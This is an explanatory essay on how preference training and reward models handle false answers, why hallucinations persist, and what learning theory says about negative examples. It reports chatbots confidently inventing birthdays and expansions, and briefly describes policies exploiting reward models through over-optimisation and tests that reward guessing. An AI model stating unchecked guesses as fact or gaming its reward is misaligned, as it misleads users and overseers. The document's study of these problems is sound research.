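# Why reward models miss false answers, and how negative feedback affects hallucination

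## How preference training works and what counts as a hallucination

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers have used it partly to reduce hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods stated as fact. Hallucinations persist, and one suspected reason is that people can judge only a few of the answers a model could give, so a false answer that nobody has judged may go uncorrected.

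In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### From raw text to preference pairs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no true-or-false labels, so every sentence in it is an example to imitate. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will tend to continue with a date, because dates follow such words, even if the correct date never appeared in the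 training text.

A base model is also bad at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and ended with trivia about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

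The standard method for getting from the first kind of behaviour to the second comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For the birthday question, a demonstration might be the correct date or "I don't know". The model is still trained to predict the next word, and all the examples are still positive. A wrong date becomes less likely only because the demonstrated answer becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to one.

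The next step introduces explicit disapproval. The researchers sampled four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked the contractors to rank them. Any two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, with a label marking the better one. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

Suppose the four answers to the birthday question are the three false dates and "I don't know". A careful rater ranks "I don't know" first, which yields three pairs in which a false date loses. The other three pairs each compare two false dates, so a false date wins unless the rater declares a tie. The label records which answer the rater judged better, but not whether either was true. For InstructGPT's training labels, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these aims conflicted. They put truthfulness and harmlessness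 first only in the final evaluation.

### A score with no zero point

The reward model turns these pairs into a number for any answer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

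$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels likely, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. A pair in which the winner already leads by 3 contributes a loss of about 0.05. If the winner trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05, and training pushes the two scores hard in opposite directions.

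Only the difference appears in either formula. Add a constant $c$ to every score for the prompt, and

$$\big(r(x,A)+c\big) - \big(r(x,B)+c\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

If "I don't know" scores 2 and "15 June" scores −1, raters should prefer the first 95% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores gives the same prediction and fits the data equally well. The amount added can differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt.

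A reward model has no built-in zero that separates true answers from false ones, so a negative score does not mean the answer is false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. The score is also not a probability that the answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that converting it to a calibrated confidence takes a further step. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, but this single shift for the whole model does not show where the boundary between true and false falls on any particular question.

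The raw score lacks a meaningful zero because the reward model is trained on comparisons, but other learned rewards can have one. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled correct or incorrect, mostly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. In these models, the logistic function converts the raw score into a probability that the answer is correct, so a raw score of 0 means even odds. The labels must come from a person or program that can identify the right answer, while a comparison requires only a preference.

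### What the policy maximises

The last step trains the language model itself, now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. The policy produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, even for answers unlike any they ranked.

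The policy does not simply chase the score. Its objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $x$ is a prompt from $D$, and $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reward model, with its own parameters $\phi$, gives the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y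 \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. If the policy comes to give "15 June" twice as often as the reference model did, each such answer adds a penalty of $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$.

The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement. Its scores are most reliable on answers like those the raters saw, and a policy that moves far from them can find bad answers that score well, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. However, it preserves the reference model's tendency to produce some falsehoods as well as its tendency to avoid others.

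The constant drops out of this objective too. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt adds 10 to the expected reward of every possible policy, so the best policy stays the same. That policy depends on how each answer scores relative to the other answers to that prompt, and on how probable the answer was to begin with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, exploits this to do without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, and from it one can write the reward of an answer in terms of the policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison that last term cancels, for the same reason that the constant did. What remains is the reward-model loss with a new quantity in place of each score, $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$,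 which is positive when the policy gives an answer more often than the reference model does and negative when it gives it less often. The loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples no new answers. A false date that appears in no pair therefore never enters the loss, and its probability can change only as a side effect of training on other answers.

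The three-step recipe of 2022 is now one part of a longer process. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on about a million preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined such checkable rewards with preference-based reward models. In 2026, several developers train specialist models and then distil them into one, though Lambert finds that recipes still vary widely.

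### Hallucinations and their opposites

A hallucination, defined simply, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. An example is the false answer "15 June", stated without hedging as Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues count a longer answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they grant that considering degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

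*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even though the Paris Games have since taken place. The distinction is useful for studying what a model learned from its data, but it is hard to apply to feedback because raters see the answer but not the training data, and can at best judge whether the answer is true.

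The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations matters more for raters. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the word contains one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says US regulators rejected an Ebola vaccine when the source article says they approved it. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the world outside the prompt or have no basis in it. They include the false birthdays and the same paper's "Parisian Tiger", an invented animal supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885.

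A rater can catch the Ebola error by reading the article, but needs outside knowledge or a search to catch a false birthday. In the best-known early result, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. They measured this on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the input, so the result doesn't show whether InstructGPT made fewer errors like the false birthday. The difference also reflects the whole training process, including demonstrations, so it doesn't isolate what the preference pairs contributed.

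A model that doesn't know the correct answer can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer because of uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots each invented an expansion when asked what "PGGB" stands for, whereas a reliable human assistant might have admitted ignorance or asked for context. OpenAI's published ranking puts a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

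Negative feedback is any training signal that lowers the probability of an answer the model could give. If a rater ranks "15 June" below "I don't know", then "15 June" becomes a negative example, and the feedback is the training signal that makes the model less likely to give it. Both the label and the signal depend on which answers are compared, so a true but clumsy answer also receives negative feedback when it loses to a better one.

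A prompt's error set is all the plausible but false answers to it. For the birthday question, these are the 364 wrong dates in a non-leap year. Coverage is the share of the error set that a reward model scores below all the acceptable answers, including "I don't know". If the true date scores 4, "I don't know" scores 2, and 273 of the wrong dates score below 2, coverage is 75%. The other 91 wrong dates score at least as high as "I don't know". Coverage only compares scores within a single prompt, so the reward scale doesn't need a meaningful zero.

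Raters can compare only a few of those dates, so the reward model scores the rest by extrapolation. Those scores may be accurate if it has learned that unsupported dates generally lose to "I don't know", or misleading if short, confident answers won most of the other comparisons. The penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference model that was already fairly likely to give some of these dates. The model may therefore keep giving a false answer that is never marked down.

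## Why labels cannot list every wrong answer

Suppose developers want to teach a reward model by direct example that each of the 364 wrong dates for Kalai's birthday is worse than "I don't know". Each date must be the rejected answer in at least one preference pair. A pair has only one rejected answer, so developers need at least 364 pairs to cover one fact about one person.

### How many false answers there are

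Preference datasets have grown much larger since InstructGPT. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs, the largest curated collection that they knew of, and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. If those 26 million pairs each ruled out one wrong birthday, they could cover all the wrong dates for about 71,000 people.

Human annotators worked only in the first stage of that project, which collected about one million pairs, many of them labelled by language models. In the second stage, the pipeline kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with it, and otherwise had language models judge the pair. For questions of fact, the human annotators had to use a search engine. Their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by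 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines and outside tools, including search.

Longer answers make the count far worse. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, and each claim has one true version and 10 plausible false ones. Each claim can then take 11 forms, and only one combination is free of errors. The number of versions with at least one error is

$$11^{20} - 1 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{20}.$$

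The possible false biographies of one person therefore outnumber the 26 million pairs by about 26 trillion to one. The figures of 20 and 10 are only illustrative, and some questions have no natural limit on the number of alternatives. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different false title, and none gave the correct year.

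Most of these false answers are very improbable, so developers can focus on the errors a model actually makes by sampling its answers and labeling them. This works well for a popular misconception that the model often repeats, but badly when the model spreads its guesses over many answers. If a model gave each of the 364 wrong dates equally often, labels on three of them would cover less than 1% of its errors.

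### When a rule can replace the list

A reward model does not need a list of errors if it can learn a rule that separates them from true answers. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and infinitely many wrong ones. A reward model that has learned the seven colours can score every other answer lower. Large gains from small datasets also suggest that reward models generalise. In an early training run by Liu and colleagues, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 pairs, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

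Rules also shrink the biography problem. If a reward model can judge claims one at a time, it needs to recognise only 20 × 10 = 200 false claims, instead of 6.7 × 10²⁰ false combinations. If it has also learned that a person has only one birthday, a label that gives the true date rules out the other 364, while a label that marks "15 June" as wrong rules out only that date.

The number of false answers therefore makes the task look harder than it is. The difficulty depends more on how many separate facts the reward model would have to learn, and on whether learning some of them helps with the others. Kalai and colleagues distinguish three cases.

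Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout any large body of text, so a model can learn to tell a valid sentence like "Greetings. How can I help?" from a misspelled one like "Greatings. How kan eye help?" A reward model that has learned these patterns can penalise a misspelling it has never seen. According to OpenAI's post on the research by Kalai and colleagues, spelling errors disappear as models grow.

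Letter counting has a pattern too, but a model may be too weak to capture it. For example, "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is valid and "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is false. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to using a straight line to separate the points inside a circle from those outside, which fails however many labelled points one has. Language models read text in chunks called tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", receives the word as something like D/EEP/SEE/K, so the individual letters are hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Fixing this kind of error takes a better model or method, and more labels may do little.

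Trigram models, an older type of language model, show the same weakness in an extreme form. They predict each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and the same is true of "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two prompts are equally common and each has just one valid ending, the model errs at least half the time.

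Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing in the wording separates the valid statement "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" from the false "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with photos of pets. An algorithm given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm could reliably predict the birthday of a new pet, even if every label were correct. Negative labels don't solve this problem, because 364 pairs about one person's birthday teach a reward model nothing about anyone else's.

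*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes this as the difference between systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, and arbitrary facts, which do not, such as the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. A model has to learn arbitrary facts from repeated mentions.

Some familiar hallucinations, such as invented references, are hard to classify. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so a model has many chances to learn them. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Invented references would then be more like errors in counting letters than like wrong birthdays.

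### From judging answers to generating them

A base model trains only on examples to imitate and never has to tell valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues call that task "Is-It-Valid" and prove that if a calibrated base model would do badly at it, the model must also generate errors.

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible strings, which could be sentences or whole documents. The set divides into valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$, with sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. Training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that contains no errors, an assumption that favours the model. The base model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate $\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$ is the probability that a string it generates is an error.

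The next step is to construct a test in which half of the items are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, each equally likely. A valid string $x$ therefore makes up $p(x)/2$ of the test, and each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$.

The base model can now serve as a classifier. It accepts a string as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability that each false string would have if the model generated nothing but falsehoods, all equally often. The share of test items that this classifier gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, and the theorem states that

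$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term measures calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of strings above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives those strings and their total probability in the training distribution.

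The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false string makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates each one that the classifier accepts with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted false strings therefore add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

The other mistake is to reject a valid string. Valid strings make up half of the test, so the share of the training distribution below the threshold is twice the share of these mistakes. The total probability the model puts below the threshold is within $\delta$ of that amount. Valid strings can account for little of it, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them below the threshold and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must go to false strings. Adding the parts for the two kinds of mistake gives the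 bound.

A version of the theorem with prompts covers the birthday question. There are 364 errors and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.275%. Suppose that the training data happen to omit this birthday, but that the source they come from always answers the question with the true date. A base model that spreads its probability evenly gives each of the 365 dates about 0.274%, just below the threshold. As a classifier it rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 50%. No answer lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is

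$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{364} - 0 \;\approx\; 99.5\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

No other way of sorting the dates would do better on average. Suppose a classifier accepts $k$ of the 365 dates and has no information about which is true. It wrongly rejects the true date with probability $(365-k)/365$ and wrongly accepts a random false date with probability $k/365$. Half of the test uses the true date and half uses false ones, so the expected error is the average of these two probabilities, which is one half for every $k$.

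The bound depends heavily on calibration, as four ways of answering this one question show.

| The model's answer | $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally often | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "15 June" (wrong) | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always the true date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |

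A model that always abstains escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated, never giving the date that its source always gives. But poor calibration does not guarantee fewer errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong date is just as badly calibrated.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. Suppose the source abstains on this question 40% of the time. A calibrated model that lacks the date will also abstain 40% of the time and guess otherwise. The bound is then about 59.5%, and guessing evenly among the possible dates gives an error rate of 59.8%. Kalai and colleagues conclude more generally that cleaning errors out of the training text and adding abstentions would not by itself remove most hallucinations.

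Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. They show that $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training favours that change. OpenAI's published calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

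### Facts that appear only once

Real training data mention some birthdays thousands of times and others never. A base model's error rate on birthdays therefore depends on how often it is asked about someone whose birthday is missing from the data. No one can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a method for estimating their share, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If many items in the sample occur only once, the next item is likely to be new.

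Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday in the set. Then the next statement from the same source has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the set.

Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the Is-It-Valid result. Their theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that "I don't know" is always acceptable. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, the fraction of examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

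$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $m$ is the size of the smallest error set among the questions. For the 100 million birthdays, $\mathrm{sr}$ is 20%, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore err at least 18% of the time. The third term matters for small datasets. With 10,000 examples it is about 90%, which leaves no useful bound at a singleton rate of 20%.

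The result can't be made much stronger. An algorithm that memorises every date it has seen, and for everyone else guesses each date with equal probability, is perfectly calibrated. In the same example, its error rate would very probably be at most 20.1%. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar pair of results, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

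The theorem uses once-seen facts only to estimate how much is missing from the data. It does not claim that models get those facts wrong. The memorising algorithm gets all of them right and errs only on people who are missing from the data. Country capitals appear over and over, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum on errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

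*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions in the 2023 work. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term. The second is that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that probability. In one version of the 2023 theorem, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so the theorem no longer guarantees hallucination when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

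Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the share of records that appear only once in the training data. They took film records from the database IMDb, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records were repeated. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the share of once-seen records increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of once-seen records because the models became less calibrated as that share grew, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the bound.

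They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. The extra examples were all true statements, so hallucination fell without any negative examples.

### What carries over to reward models

The theorems concern base models. Applying them to a reward model is an inference, because a reward model isn't a probability distribution over text and it learns from explicit negative examples. But the calculation that gave an expected error of one half does carry over, because it assumed only that the classifier had no information about the true date. It didn't depend on how the classifier learned or whether it saw negative examples.

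If a reward model's training included no information about a person's birthday, the true date is equally likely to be any of the 365 dates, whatever scores the model gives them. On average, then, at most half of the false dates score below the true one. Coverage is the share of errors that score below every acceptable answer, so it averages at most 50% for such facts, however many labels about other people the model was trained on.

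The reward model can still score every date below "I don't know". This rule requires no knowledge of anyone's birthday, and a policy that followed it would stop inventing birthdays. But the rule also penalises correct dates. To avoid penalising Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, the reward model has to distinguish facts the policy can probably recall from those it probably can't. That may be easier than learning the facts themselves. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, while a model that can answer some has to estimate its confidence.

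Hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Feedback can also move a policy away from the calibration that makes a base model guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain mainly to tests that reward guessing. But preference pairs can directly teach a reward model to favour abstention only if raters see "I don't know" among the answers they compare and prefer it to a confidently stated date that they haven't checked.

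## What learning theory proves about negative examples

The theorems on base models assume that a model learns from a limited sample of text. In an older branch of learning theory, researchers drop this limit and study whether a learner with endless true examples and unlimited computing power could ever work out which other statements are false. Mark Gold framed the question as a game in 1967, and the results explain why theorists give negative examples so much weight.

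### Gold's game

In the game, a language is any set of strings, such as the set of grammatical English sentences. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reading that suits hallucination better, in which each string is a statement and each language is the set of statements that are true in one possible world.

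An opponent picks a language $K$ from a list $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$ that the learner knows, then reveals the strings of $K$ one at a time. The opponent may use any order and may repeat strings, but must eventually reveal every string in $K$. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, its guess is always $K$. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner is never told whether a guess was right and never sees a string labelled as outside $K$.

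Suppose $L_i$ is the set of multiples of $i$, and the opponent has picked $L_4$. The learner sees 8, 20, 4, 12 and so on. The 8 rules out $L_3$, because 8 is not a multiple of 3. But every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2, so nothing the opponent reveals can rule out $L_2$, or $L_1$, which contains every positive whole number. True examples rule out a language only if it omits one of them, so they can't rule out a language that contains all the truths and some falsehoods as well. One negative example, "6 is not in the language", would rule out both $L_1$ and $L_2$.

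The learner can still win this game by always guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. The opponent must reveal 4 at some point, and from then on the greatest common divisor is 4. Karbasi and colleagues, who use this example, mistakenly state that no hallucination detector exists for this collection, which by their own theorem would mean that no learner can identify it. The learner's strategy is to guess the smallest language that fits the examples, so it works only when there is one.

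Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a collection of arithmetic progressions where that bet fails. The argument needs only the language of all integers and, for each integer $n$, the language "all integers from $n$ upwards". The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually make that guess, because it could be correct. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on forever. The opponent eventually reveals every integer, so $K$ is the language of all integers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

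In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each language in the collection needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any smaller language from the collection that lies inside it. For the multiples of 4, the number 4 is enough. The language of all integers has no tell-tale if the collection also includes "all integers from $n$ upwards" for every $n$, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member and so fits inside one of these smaller languages. Few collections of interest meet this condition, and even the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise, do not.

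Angluin's condition also shows when a learner doesn't need negative examples. Suppose that every statement is about a birthday, and that every world on the list gives each person exactly one. Any two worlds then disagree about somebody's birthday, so neither can contain all the truths of the other plus some extra ones. The condition therefore holds, and true birthdays are enough to identify the world, given that the opponent must reveal all of them. References are harder, because a list of a researcher's real papers is consistent with a world in which she wrote one more. True examples alone therefore never contradict an invented title.

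### Producing new true statements

Gold's game requires more of a learner than a chatbot needs to do, because a chatbot can produce true statements without knowing the exact boundary between true and false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore changed the goal. After each example, the learner must output a string it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to $K$. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection that can be written as a list $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$.

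The integer game becomes easy under this rule. Once an integer has been revealed, every larger integer is also in the true language, whichever language that is, so the learner can count upwards.

At step $t$, the general algorithm takes the first $t$ languages on the list and discards any that lack a string the opponent has revealed. It then marks a surviving language as critical if it lies inside every survivor earlier on the list. Each critical language therefore lies inside the critical one before it, and the learner outputs an unseen string from the last critical language.

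Suppose that $K$ is 50th on the list. Each of the 49 languages before it either contains all of $K$ or lacks some string in $K$. For each language that lacks a string, the opponent must eventually reveal such a string, and the learner then discards that language. After the last of these is discarded, $K$ is a subset of every remaining language before it, so it joins the chain permanently. The last language in the chain is then $K$ itself or a subset of $K$, and either way its strings are true. The learner never has to identify $K$, and it needs no negative examples.

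This safety can reduce variety, because the chain may keep growing and its last language may cover less and less of $K$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase, in which the learner draws from languages that are too large, to hallucination. They compare the later phase to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

### Detecting hallucinations

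A reward model judges answers and does not produce them, so the detection problem that Karbasi and colleagues study is closer to its task. The opponent again reveals the strings of $K$, but there is now also a language model, represented by the set $G$ of statements it can output. The detector may check whether any statement is in $G$. At each step it gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, which here means that $G$ contains at least one statement outside $K$. The detector succeeds if, from some step on, its verdict is always right.

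The first theorem is that, with only true examples, a detector exists for exactly those collections that a learner can identify. One direction of the proof is simple. A learner that identifies $K$ ends up with a complete standard of truth, and a detector can check the model's statements against that standard one by one.

In the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner can give it each candidate language in turn, as if that language were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains a falsehood, while the true examples rule out every candidate that lacks a truth. Only $K$ passes both tests, so the first candidate on the list to pass both will eventually be $K$. Any detector therefore yields an identifier, much as a generator yielded a classifier in the Is-It-Valid argument. Identification is impossible for most collections, so detection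 from true examples is impossible for them too.

The second theorem assumes different training data, in which the opponent goes through every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. With these labels, a detector exists for every countable collection.

The proof uses a detector that checks whether the model can output each statement labelled false. The detector reports that the model hallucinates once it finds such a statement, and reports that the model is clean until then. If the model is clean, it can output none of the false statements, so the verdict is right from the first step. If the model can output some falsehood $x$, the opponent labels $x$ at some finite step. The detector then finds $x$ in $G$, and its verdict is right from that point on.

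This result depends on each false statement eventually receiving a label. The detector infers nothing about unlabelled statements and does not use the true examples or the list of candidate languages, so it is in effect a lookup table. If a model's only false answer about Kalai's birthday is "15 June", the detector reports no hallucinations until the label for that date arrives, even if it has already received labels for the other 363 wrong dates. Labelling all $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ false versions of the illustrative biography at a million per second would take about 21 million years.

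A verdict of "hallucinates" is final because the detector has found a specific false statement that the model can output, whereas "clean" means only that it has found none so far. No finite number of labels can certify an infinite set of statements, so the theorem gives developers no point at which they can stop labelling. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs, and whether it still works when some labels are wrong. They suggest the easier goal of detecting only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

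Karbasi and colleagues present the two theorems as theoretical support for RLHF, but the connection is loose. A label in the second theorem marks one statement as true or false, which a preference pair does not do. The theorem also concerns a single verdict on a whole model, while a reward model has to score each answer. A reward model that has learned a good rule could do far better than a lookup table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward model's rule is right. Karbasi and colleagues also call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but by their first theorem this is true only for collections that fail Angluin's condition.

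### Validity against breadth

A model can avoid every falsehood by producing very little. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the example of a model that outputs only "I am a language model". They ask whether a model can avoid falsehoods and still cover the whole truth.

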